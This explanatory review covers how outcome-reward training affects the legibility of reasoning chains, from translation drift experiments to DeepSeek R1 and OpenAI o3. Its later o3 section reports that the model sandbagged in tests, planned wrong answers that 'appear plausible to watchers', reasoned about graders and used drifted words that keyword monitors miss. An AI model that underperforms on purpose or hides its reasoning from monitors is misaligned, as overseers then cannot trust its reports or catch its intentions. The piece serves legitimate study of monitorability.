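- Clara writes "4 pens cost 12 dollars, and 20 − 12 = 8" and takes her answer from the last number.
- Victor writes "vq12 rr8" and decodes his answer from that.
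- Ignatius writes the same sentence as Clara but works out the answer internally, and would say 8 after any chain.

All three have a marginal log-likelihood of ln 0.9, or −0.105. A training objective that depends only on answer likelihood therefore gives Clara no advantage, even though Victor's chain is illegible and Ignatius's has no influence on his answer.

The same argument works for any model and any one-to-one code f that turns each chain into a different string. A second model could write f(z) as often as the first writes z, and answer after f(z) as the first answers after z. Every term in the sum over chains would be the same, so the marginal likelihood would be too. The case of Ignatius is simpler, because if p(y|x,z) is the same for every z, the model can write any chain without changing its score.

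In practice, which of these models training produces depends on the starting point. A network trained on human text can already get from "20 − 12" to 8, but it would have to learn a private code from scratch, so Clara is a more likely result than Victor. This is a weaker argument against Ignatius, because a pretrained model can also do easy sums without writing them down.

A good reply to these objections is that the model isn't shown the answer at test time. It writes the chain before the answer, so the chain could influence the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic explanation came after its answer, so it could not have done so. TRICE goes further and assumes that the answer is a function of the chain. The accuracy figures also suggest that chains contribute to the answers on harder problems. PaLM 2-M scored 19.4% on GSM8K when trained to answer directly and over 70% with TRICE. Zelikman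 and colleagues make a similar argument for STaR, but concede that a model could still choose an answer immediately and then write a justification for it.

The reply shows that having a chain matters, at least on problems that the model can't solve without writing out steps. It is weaker evidence that the individual steps matter. The function in TRICE extracts only the final answer, so the assumption also holds for the house flipper's chain, even though its answer contradicts everything before it. A model that writes its chain first also still has the question in its context when it writes the final answer, so it can work out the answer directly from the question. Markovian training prevents this by removing the question.

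## Translation through English: a message trained only for its result

Machine translation provided an early controlled demonstration of how answer-only training can affect readable text. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) connected two translation models. The first turned a French sentence into English, and the second turned that English into German without seeing the French. The researchers then trained the two models together, with a reward that depended only on the German, and tracked how the English changed.

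The German improved during training, but the English got much worse. Researchers call this language drift, which happens when a model's wording moves away from ordinary human usage as it is trained to succeed at a task. Others had already seen drift in models trained to negotiate, but it is hard to measure in a conversation because many replies are reasonable. The translation data included a human version of each sentence in all three languages, so Lee and colleagues could score the English and the German separately.

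### The English sentence as a latent variable

Write x for the French sentence, z for the English one and y for the reference German. *Integrated Training for Sequence-to-Sequence Models Using Non-Autoregressive Transformer* (2021), a later paper on translating through a third language, treats the middle sentence as a latent variable and sums over all its possible values:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p_A(z\mid x)\,p_B(y\mid z)$$

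The objective is again the marginal likelihood, with an English sentence in place of the reasoning chain. Model A's reward is log p_B(y|z), the log-probability that model B assigns to the reference German y given A's English z. B learns by supervised training to produce the reference German from whatever English it receives. A's update is the chain term from before, and B's is the answer term. Neither update includes the reference English, which the researchers used only to measure drift.

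The sum is the same as the one for reasoning models, except that p_B(y|z) replaces p(y|x,z) because B can't see the French. B therefore can't behave like Ignatius, who ignored his chain and worked from the question, but it can still behave like Victor, who read his answer off a private code.

### How the scores moved

Lee and colleagues first trained each model separately on transcripts of talks, so the middle language started out as English. For the joint training they used Multi30k, a set of about 30,000 image captions in several languages. Nothing rewarded model A for ending its sentences, and it tended to repeat the same token, so they limited each English message to the length of the French original.

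The scores below are in BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The researchers tested two remedies, the fluency score and the image score.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only B trained, A frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained on the German reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
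| German reward and image score | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| German reward and fluency score | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| German reward and both scores | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Joint training raised the German score by 8 points and lowered the English score by 15, more than half its value. Training B alone had already raised the German score by 6 points, so most of the improvement did not require any drift, and joint training added about 2 more points.

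A's English messages were poor translations, so the lower BLEU score doesn't just reflect different but equally good wording. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, A wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". B turned this into a German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table, which is nearly right. For another caption, A described a child sitting on a rock as "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and B's German matched the reference exactly. In one run, A used "punk" in its messages for 15 of the 35 development captions whose English reference contained "child". No training text linked the two words, so the models must have learned this meaning during joint training.

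Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeated the experiment with a different training method, which passes the error signal from the German back through the English words. The German score rose 11.3 points and the English score fell 10.2, so the drift was not limited to the original algorithm.

### Fluency and meaning as constraints

Lee and colleagues tried to keep the English in place by adding two terms to A's reward:

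$$R=\log p_B(y\mid z)+\beta_{LM}\log p_{LM}(z)+\beta_G\log p_G(\text{image}\mid z)$$

The first addition is the fluency score, the probability that a separate language model trained on English text assigns to the message. The second is a score for how well the message identifies the photograph that goes with the caption, computed by another model trained to match pictures with captions. Each β value sets the strength of one term.

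The fluency score depends on z alone, so a well-formed sentence about the wrong thing can still score well. In an invented example from Lee and colleagues, the intended message is "2 elephants and 1 lion", but a model under a fluency constraint sends "democracy is a political system". If B learned to translate that sentence as the German for two elephants and a lion, the message would satisfy both terms of the reward.

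The real outputs had the same weakness, though it was less extreme. Using sentences from the talks, the researchers counted how often a word in the human English also appeared in A's version. Adding the fluency score raised this figure from 36% to 84% for full stops and from 22% to 55% for "to". It rose only from 38% to 39% for nouns and from 17% to 18% for verbs, and it fell from 32% to 21% for adjectives. Fluency training restored the grammatical words, which are common in any English text, but did almost nothing for the words that carry the content. Adding the image score as well brought the figure to 43% for nouns, 26% for verbs and 33% for adjectives.

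The old man's jacket shows the same difference. With the fluency score alone, the English became almost grammatical but left out the word "black", and the German left out the colour too. With both scores, A wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table", and the German was correct.

On its own, the image score improved the English by less than 2 points, perhaps because a jumble of the right nouns can still identify a picture. It also has no obvious counterpart for most reasoning chains, since no photograph shows whether a step in algebra is right. The KL penalty used in current training is a closer substitute. Its reference model conditions on the question when assigning a probability to the chain, so the penalty would count against a fluent sentence about democracy in an answer to the pen question.

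The constraints also improved performance on the task in this experiment. The German score rose from 24.51 to 27.87 with both in place, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models having a smaller and more stable set of languages to search. But the effect depends on how the constraint works. Lu and colleagues tested a method that mixes in continued training on human translations. Enough of this training stopped the drift, but at the strongest setting the German score was 3.6 points lower than with their own method.

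Their method alternates two phases. A copy of the pair trains on the German reward for a while, and then the original A imitates the copy's English for a limited number of steps, enough to pick up regular patterns but not most of the oddities. German improved by 12.6 points, and English kept its original score. When the researchers stopped the imitation phases partway through and trained on the German reward alone, the English score dropped sharply while German kept improving, so the pressure to drift had evidently not gone away.

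### Drift in form, in word meaning and in use

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) divides language drift into three kinds. It studies a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick it out. The speaker began as an ordinary captioning model and was then trained on whether the listener chose correctly.

Structural drift is a change in a message's form. One speaker described a camping scene as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Lazaridou and colleagues measured this drift by the message's log-probability under a language model, which fell from about −9 before the reward training to −442 after it. A KL penalty brought it back to about −12. Yet human listeners chose the right picture only 69% of the time when they read messages trained with the penalty, compared with 78% for the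 original captions, so the penalty restored the messages' form better than their usefulness.

Semantic drift is a change in what words mean. For example, one speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground, and in another case "punk" referred to a child. A language model given the picture detects this drift better than one given only the text.

Pragmatic drift is a change in how a listener interprets a sentence that is fluent and true. One speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess which one was meant, but the listener that had trained with this speaker chose correctly. In training, the sentence had gained some further meaning for the pair, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the image.

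The researchers isolated this third kind by letting the speaker choose only from captions that people had written for the picture. As training adjusted more of the two networks, the trained listener's success rose from 88% to 96%, while human listeners' success fell from 92% to 88%. The fall is small, but it happened even though every message was correct English written by a person. Nothing in such messages would justify a lower score from a legibility grader like the one Emmons and colleagues used.

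A reward for task success can't correct swapped meanings, as Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, prove for a very small game. An instructor sees one of two shapes and sends "push red" or "push blue", and an executor then presses a button. The reward depends on the shape and the button, not on the message. If a is the probability that the instructor sends the literally correct message, and b the probability that the executor obeys it literally, the expected reward is

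$$ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

This equals 1 when both follow English or both reverse it. Training that follows the gradient ends in the reversed language whenever a + b starts below 1. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, the executor initially obeys more than half the time, but the instructor is wrong so often that the executor learns to do the opposite of what it reads.

Jacob and colleagues also prove that the swap does not occur in this game if two instructors whose tasks call for opposite buttons share one executor that initially obeys more often than not. In a more complex strategy game, they paired trained executors with an instructor that imitated human players. An executor trained on three versions of the rules won 60.7% of its games, compared with 48.4% for one trained on a single version.

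### From two small translators to one large model

Current reasoning models are trained on the same kind of reward, and drift has been reported in deployed ones such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o3, but they are very different from the translators. Each translator was a one-layer network with 256 hidden units that had learned its English from a single collection of talks. A large pretrained model starts with a much stronger tendency to use ordinary language. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs favours the solutions to a new task that are closest to the starting model in KL divergence. If a model can already solve a problem in English, the closest solution is probably in English too. This doesn't guarantee that the model will keep to ordinary English, since A also learned from its own outputs and still drifted. But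 A's training included a bonus for varied word choice, and its partner adapted to whatever it wrote.

The second difference is that one model now both writes and reads the chain. With two models, B could learn that "punk" means "child" without changing how A understands the word. In a single model, the weights that would have to change also serve every other use of the word. The result on shared executors suggests that this should help keep meanings stable, at least if training covers varied tasks. But nothing requires the chain to be understandable to anyone else, and the answer term still trains the model to get the right answer from whatever it has written.

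The translators also had to pass everything through the English, so their messages stayed informative even when they were unreadable. A reasoning model, like Ignatius, can work from the question instead, so the translation experiment could not have shown whether chains become vague or empty.

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) looked for drift in single pretrained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on GSM8K, either with outcome rewards or to imitate written solutions, and had other models guess each answer from part of the chain without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the chains from outcome-reward training were harder to follow, even when the versions compared had similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

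Sullivan and Koller argue that drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour. Before training, Qwen already produced the right answer to about 61% of the problems, compared with about 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma, though Qwen often kept writing after it. The explanation fits these results, but they come from only three models and one dataset. The drift was much milder than in 2019. In a problem about a dog whose grooming costs $100 before a discount, the Llama model called this "the cost of the dog" and still reached the right answer, $70.

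They also prove that outcome rewards place no upper limit on drift, and that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. The second result is weaker than it sounds. Their measure of drift is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big)\big]$$

which compares the model π with human writers on answers as well as chains. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never does is infinitely far from them by this measure, however clearly it writes. Sullivan and Koller accept that the chains need not change, but reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a right answer after the usual wrong reasoning would mean that the words had changed their meaning. That reply does not cover a model that writes correct reasoning in plain language. Nor does the proof conflict with the translation results, where the constraints that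 brought back most of the English also produced better German.

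## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1: mixed languages and a disputed measurement

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero and R1, two reasoning models far larger than Sullivan and Koller's, with 671 billion parameters each. R1-Zero learned to reason from rewards for correct answers and correct format. DeepSeek found its chains hard to read and gave R1 several extra stages of training, partly to fix this.

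### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Developers usually fine-tune a model on written examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, skipped that step for R1-Zero because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to predict text, mainly in English and Chinese.

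The prompt instructed the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. For accuracy, a program checked the answer by comparing a mathematics result with the correct one or by running test cases on code. The format reward depended on whether the model had used the markers. Neither part depended on the content of the reasoning. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the team avoided neural networks as graders for these tasks because models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

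For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and training compared them with each other. The advantage of response i, which sets how strongly a training step makes it more or less probable, is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where r is the reward. Suppose all 16 responses use the right format and 4 of them are correct. Each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A correct chain that switches to Chinese for a few sentences gets the same +1.73 as a correct chain written entirely in English.

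R1-Zero's training included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, the same value Tang and colleagues used for JEPO. However, the team replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run. The penalty therefore slowed drift within each 400-step stretch but did not limit how far the model could move from DeepSeek-V3-Base over the whole run.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common after step 8,000. Outcome rewards changed the style of the chains, but these words did not make them harder to read, since a reader can easily follow a "wait" and the correction after it.

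Guo and colleagues also reported that R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and occasionally combined English and Chinese in one chain. They attributed the mixing to the base model's training on several languages. But ARC Prize, the organisation behind a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, tested R1-Zero on those puzzles in January 2025 and found little or no incoherence. R1-Zero scored 14% on the puzzles and R1 scored 15%.

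### How R1's developers made its chains more readable

R1 went through four stages of training, which alternated between fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning:

1. The team fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included chains from R1-Zero that the team had filtered and human annotators had corrected.
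2. Reinforcement learning followed, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. The team sampled new chains from the resulting model and kept the correct ones, but discarded any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 of these reasoning examples, along with 200,000 examples of other tasks, went into a second round of fine-tuning.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning covered general requests as well as reasoning. The reward for helpfulness looked only at the summary after the chain, so as to interfere less with the reasoning, while the reward for harmlessness looked at the chain too.

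The language-consistency reward in the second and fourth stages is the share of the chain's words that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

A 200-word chain with 180 words in English and 20 in Chinese scores 0.9 when the target language is English. The team added this score directly to the rest of the reward, so a correct chain with some Chinese in it still gets a higher total reward than a wrong chain entirely in English.

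Because rewards are compared within each group, a small difference in language can have a large effect on training. Suppose all 16 responses to a question are correct, 15 are entirely in English, and one is 10% Chinese. Without the language reward, all 16 get the same reward and the question provides no training signal. With it, the mixed-language response gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26. The pressure to use one language is therefore strongest on easy questions, where correctness no longer separates the responses.

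To measure the effect of this reward, the team trained a much smaller model with and without it. This was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on R1's readable examples. The language consistency of its chains gradually declined during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Math accuracy was about the same either way, and coding accuracy was slightly lower with the reward.

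This experiment is better evidence about outcome rewards than the description of R1-Zero, because its two runs differed in only one way. It also shows that a readable starting point was not enough to keep the chains in one language. The performance loss from the language-consistency reward is less certain at R1's full size, because the comparison used a model about a hundredth as large.

Guo and colleagues tested R1 after each of its four stages. The scores below are percentages of correct answers. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and CNMO is a Chinese mathematics contest.

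| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 |
| R1, finished | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 |

Fine-tuning on readable examples lowered the AIME score by 19 points compared with R1-Zero, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Later stages recovered that loss, but R1 still scored below R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA Diamond. Training for readability may have lowered those two scores, but its effect can't be isolated because each stage also changed the training questions and other parts of the reward. R1 did better on most other tests, including those for code and following instructions.

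The language reward only measures the share of words in the target language. A string of unrelated English words would earn the full reward, as would the translators' use of "punk" for "child", while a clear explanation that quotes a Chinese term would score slightly lower. In *CLORE*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a wider range of problems. During training, a second model edits the correct chains, deleting repetition, illegible or irrelevant passages, and any exploration after the solution is settled. The main model then learns to prefer the edited version to its own.

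Wu and colleagues tested this on the same 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had used. On MATH-500, chains averaged 1,514 tokens, compared with 2,138 under ordinary outcome-reward training, and accuracy was 76.8% rather than 74.8%. On Minerva, accuracy was lower, at 26.9% compared with 29.0%. Before using an edit, the method checks that the final answer is still correct. This check would not detect the deletion of a passage that looked irrelevant but had influenced the answer, so the method could make chains more legible but less faithful.

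### Why models mix languages

The finished R1 still mixes languages. Guo and colleagues list this among its limitations and warn that R1 may reason in English when someone asks a question in, say, Arabic. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) measured mixing across models and languages, using the entropy of the languages in each chain. The entropy is zero when a chain uses only one language, and for two languages it is highest when each makes up half. Entropy rose with task difficulty. In mathematics, for example, it was higher for college questions than for elementary-school ones.

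Final answers stayed much closer to the language of the question than the chains did. The paper attributes this to training rewards that usually depend only on the answer.

The effect of mixing languages on accuracy seems to depend on the language of the question. The researchers forced models to write their chains in only Latin script or only Han script (Chinese characters). This raised accuracy on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, but lowered it on questions in English, French and Chinese when the forced script did not match the question's. So always requiring chains in the user's language could make a model less accurate for some users, although it would make the chains easier for them to read.

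The paper also suggests that models mix languages because they switch to the ones they already favour internally. The researchers used the logit lens, a technique that turns the activity in a model's intermediate layers into predictions of the next word, and found that the scripts in these predictions resembled those in the written chains. This cause fits DeepSeek's explanation that the base model had learned mainly from English and Chinese. The study did not include R1-Zero, so it doesn't show how much of R1-Zero's mixing had this cause.

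An internal preference does not explain why mixing increases during training. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through outcome-reward training. On English problems from MATH-500, the paper's measure of language mixing rose from 25% to 100%. At each point in training, responses that mixed languages earned higher rewards on average than single-language responses to the same question, so training made mixed responses more probable.

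This is the covariance effect from the posterior calculation, with language in place of legibility, and it can occur even if the mixing did not cause the higher rewards. Switching to Chinese may have helped the model reason, or the switches may have been more common in chains that were good for other reasons. DeepSeek's experiment favours the second explanation, at least for mathematics, where suppressing the mixing had almost no effect on accuracy.

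Mixed language is also a mild form of illegibility. Someone who reads both English and Chinese can follow such a chain, and anyone else can translate it. Nonsense is more serious, and one study appeared to find a lot of it in R1.

### The same experiment on another company's servers

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so any company can host the model, and many researchers use it through these companies. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) reported that R1 often wrote unreadable chains. In one chain, for a chemistry question, R1 gave the number of possible products as "PHÂN Laoboot" and then answered 2.

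A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist doubted that training had caused this. nostalgebraist had used R1 extensively and found its chains long but fluent, even on hard questions. But some hosts seemed to run the model incorrectly, and it would then produce what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", a jumble of seemingly random words and fragments. Token soup appeared in answers as well as in chains, which is a reason to suspect a technical fault, since a model that garbled its answers in training would have lost its reward.

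nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran Jose's code again with a different host. The experiment uses 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, with the multiple-choice options removed to make them harder. R1 answers each question three times, and another model, GPT-4o, scores each chain for illegibility, with higher scores for less legible text. Jose's requests had all gone to a company called Targon. nostalgebraist first tried two other hosts, Novita and Azure, but Azure often returned no final answer, apparently because the model ran out of space while still reasoning. The final run used only Novita.

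| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Standard deviation | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No chain from Novita scored above 5, and only three scored exactly 5. (Jose's paper had reported that 29.4% of R1's chains scored above 7. nostalgebraist could not reproduce that figure from the published data, but the average matched.)

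Both companies were supposedly running the same trained model, and the questions and judge were the same, so R1's training can't explain the difference between the two columns. But that alone doesn't show which host was at fault. Novita might have altered the model in a way that happened to make its chains tidier.

The accuracy figures help to rule this out. If the strange text had been a useful private code that R1 had learned, R1 should have done worse on a host that removed it, but it did better on Novita. With about 300 answers from each host, the 4-point difference in correct answers could easily be chance, but the difference of more than 11 points in incorrect answers is harder to explain that way. As one would expect, that larger difference was concentrated on questions whose Targon chains were hard to read. Where those chains had an average illegibility of at least 7, R1 was wrong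 78% of the time on Targon and 48% on Novita.

nostalgebraist did not identify what had gone wrong at Targon. One common suspect is quantization, which means storing a model's weights with less numerical precision to save memory. Jose recalled that the hosts with legible chains had been the ones labelled as quantized, and had taken the others to be more faithful to the original model. But as far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita both used the same 8-bit format, so quantization alone does not explain the result.

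Jose replied that the argument was convincing, that bad hosting had contaminated the results, and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose added that testing the model's capability on each host would have been better than relying on the labels. But Jose did not concede that illegible text is useless. A model might get some benefit from such text even if legible reasoning would work better, and a model that could use text its monitors can't read would still be a concern. nostalgebraist agreed that the re-run did not test this. One way to test it would be to cut each chain where it stops making sense and see whether the answers get worse.

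DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nobody can compare the two hosts with an official version. Jose thought the results for Qwen models depended less on the choice of host, but was not confident about this.

The re-run removes what had looked like strong evidence that outcome rewards can turn a large model's reasoning into gibberish. It does not show that outcome rewards leave reasoning legible, because DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to write readable chains. R1-Zero would be a better test, but the re-run did not include it. DeepSeek itself reported R1-Zero's readability problems, so a faulty outside host can't explain them.

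### What a legibility score measures

The judge's comments on the three worst chains from Novita mention unfamiliar chemical notation, repetition and a convoluted explanation of how to name a compound. These problems make a text hard to follow but not meaningless. Jose also acknowledged that GPT-4o had given some chains inflated scores because their reasoning was difficult, although this seemed a smaller problem than the hosting.

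A single scale for difficult text and nonsense can hide the difference between them. An average of 4.3 could come from 300 chains that are all rather hard to read, or from a mixture of clear chains and complete nonsense. The larger standard deviation for Targon suggests a mixture, and reading the chains at the top of the scale confirms it. Those chains also matter most for monitoring, because even a patient expert who can work through difficult chemistry can get nothing from "PHÂN Laoboot".

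Language mixing also makes the scores harder to interpret. On Emmons and colleagues' scale, a fluent English chain for an Arabic question would get 0, the same score as an incoherent string of tokens. That may be the right score for an Arabic speaker who reads no English, but it is weak evidence that the model's reasoning has drifted from human language.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and discusses the limits of using a language model as the judge. Someone who finds illegible chains in an open model now has good reason to run a standard benchmark on the same host before attributing the illegibility to training. If the model scores well below its published results, or its final answers also contain nonsense, the host is the more likely cause.

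### Whether weaker models can use the chain

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tests legibility without a judge's opinion, by having a weaker model continue from part of a chain. The researchers gave two small models longer and longer parts of each chain and recorded when they got the right answer. Their main score, transfer utility, is the average accuracy over all these lengths.

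Suppose a small model fails with the first quarter and the first half of a chain, but succeeds with three quarters and with the whole of it. The chain's score is 0.5. If the chain had stated the answer in its first sentence, the score would have been 1, so a shortcut rationale can do very well. A second score is designed to catch this. For each chain, the researchers find the point p at which the small model first succeeds, and then measure how evenly these points are spread over the N possible positions:

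$$-\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{p}h(p)\log h(p)$$

Here h(p) is the share of chains whose first success comes at point p. The result is 0 if the first success always comes at the same point (for example, if every chain opens with the answer) and 1 if every point is equally common. The researchers also recalculated the main score using only the text before the answer first appeared, and the models' ranking stayed broadly similar.

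They applied these measures to about 84,000 chains from 12 open models, on problems in mathematics, science and logic. R1 came third on transfer utility, but its chains were the second longest and it came tenth on the second score. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh on transfer utility. Across all the models, higher accuracy went with slightly lower transfer utility (a correlation of −0.39). Some of the most accurate models evidently leave out steps that a weaker reader would need.

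R1's high rank is some evidence that its chains are usable, but it doesn't bear directly on the dispute about token soup. The researchers used only problems that all the large models had solved. In Jose's data, 42 of the 60 most illegible chains led to wrong answers, so a filter for correct answers would have removed most of them.

The researchers then asked small models to judge whether a chain's reasoning was correct, which is closer to what a monitor does. In mathematics, chains with high transfer utility were easier to check. When a larger model had planted an error in some of the chains, a model's transfer utility correlated at 0.90 with the share of the monitor's alarms that were justified. R1's chains were among the easiest to check. GPT-OSS-120B's chains were much harder to check, especially when the errors were its own rather than planted.

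On GPQA, which includes the questions Jose used, this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for chain length. They suggest that a small model can check a line of algebra but not a chemistry fact it never learned. A chain may therefore be readable but of little use to a monitor that lacks the relevant knowledge. The study had no human readers, so it doesn't show how closely the scores match what a person would find legible.

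## OpenAI's o3: unusual words and the dispute over their cause

OpenAI released the reasoning model o3 in April 2025. Its reasoning chains are mostly in English, but they use ordinary words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" where a person wouldn't. Many of the public examples come from a study later that year by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The study looked for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A badly configured outside host probably caused R1's token soup, but that can't explain o3's chains, because OpenAI runs o3 on its own service.

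*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) collects several examples. In one, o3's chain describes a plan to make bad predictions on purpose but still "appear plausible to watchers". "Watchers" is a slightly odd name for people who might check the work, but the sentence makes sense. Another chain has no argument that a reader could follow. It contains "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times.

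The anti-scheming study compared how often such words appeared in o3's chains and in ordinary web text. In the figures 1a3orn reproduces, "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in chains about science questions as in human text, and 6,943 times as frequent in chains from alignment tests. At 8,344 times its normal rate, a word that usually appears once in 10 million words would appear about once every 1,200 words.

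A count like this shows which words appear too often, but not whether their meanings have changed. The changes in meaning turned out to have a different history.

### Words that changed meaning during reward training

In March 2026 OpenAI published a post by Bronson Schoen, who had led the anti-scheming study, and Jenny Nitishinskaya. They studied metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone outside the prompt's scenario might grade or oversee a task. They examined snapshots of o3 taken during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. In one test, the prompt forbade the model to use code for its calculations, and the model considered whether anyone would notice if it did.

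Metagaming became more common as training went on. The share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tests. Longer chains don't explain the increase, because in a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

As the reasoning changed, the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", which were rare early in the run, became more frequent. A growing share of their uses referred to something outside the scenario, such as whatever would grade the answer. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find these words, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions" stand out at once. In a game, "scoreboard" may refer to the players' score, so someone has to read the passage to tell whether the model means its own grader.

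"Redwood" is harder for an outsider to interpret. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed METR's tests to Redwood. OpenAI found that the model used the word for nearly anything connected with safety or evaluation, and used it more often than "OpenAI" across five of the anti-scheming tests. Read literally, the word suggests that the model had a false belief about who was testing it, but it may only have meant "the testers".

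This is semantic drift, like the translators' use of "punk" for "child", but milder. It also affects the parts of a chain that matter most for monitoring, since a search for "grader" or "test" would miss a passage about watchers. The post doesn't establish that the reward for correct answers alone caused the drift, because the researchers studied one run in depth and OpenAI has not published every part of the reward. The researchers did show that the drift began before safety training, so that stage was not its origin.

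In an online discussion of the post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen explained more fully why the chains are hard to read. They are so long, disorderly and dependent on the model's own vocabulary that they fit many incompatible explanations of its behaviour. In one sandbagging test, where a high score would keep the model from being deployed, the chain includes a question about how the testers could tell a cunning model from an incompetent one, followed by "But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance". "But overshadow parted illusions" appears where a person might write "but there's a catch", and a reader can follow the surrounding argument. The model's final decision is to answer badly to demonstrate cunning, but experiments that altered the scenario did not make clear whether this was the real reason for its behaviour.

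### Loops that followed safety training

The repetitive passages have a different history. After OpenAI released more chains from before o3's safety training, Schoen reported that loops such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were much rarer in those chains than in the finished model's. Schoen was surprised to conclude that safety training was largely responsible.

OpenAI's safety training included deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Part of this was supervised fine-tuning on reasoning chains. Unlike reward training, this fine-tuning makes the exact wording of a supplied chain more probable without rewarding the answer.

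If the loops became common only during the later stage, pressure to raise the answer's probability did not cause that increase. Reward training may still have contributed indirectly, because it had already made some of the odd words common, as "overshadow parted illusions" shows, and safety training could have turned that habit into a loop. The comparison between snapshots also doesn't identify which part of safety training caused the loops, or why fine-tuning on supplied chains would make a model repeat itself.

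This finding makes the loops a poor example of what reinforcement learning does to language when nobody controls the wording, although they are the most striking excerpts and people often use them that way. The word "watchers" is a much better example.

### Rival explanations

1a3orn described six possible causes of strange wording and suggested that several may operate together. Two more, inheritance from an older model and a poor training setup, came up in the later dispute. The table gives the main predictions of all eight.

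| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Useful shorthand | Deleting the odd words lowers accuracy a great deal |
| Useless words that happened to accompany reward | Deleting them costs little or nothing |
| A reset that clears repetitive text from the model's recent context | The words come in large blocks, and deleting them costs some accuracy |
| Drift because nothing anchors the wording | Penalizing odd wording costs no accuracy |
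| Deliberate hiding from human readers | The words are more common in alignment tests than in science questions |
| Conflict between learned habits | Odd wording appears on unusual questions and grows little during training |
| Inheritance from an earlier model's chains | A new model has the odd vocabulary before its own reward training starts |
| A poor training setup | A better setup makes chains readable with no loss of accuracy |

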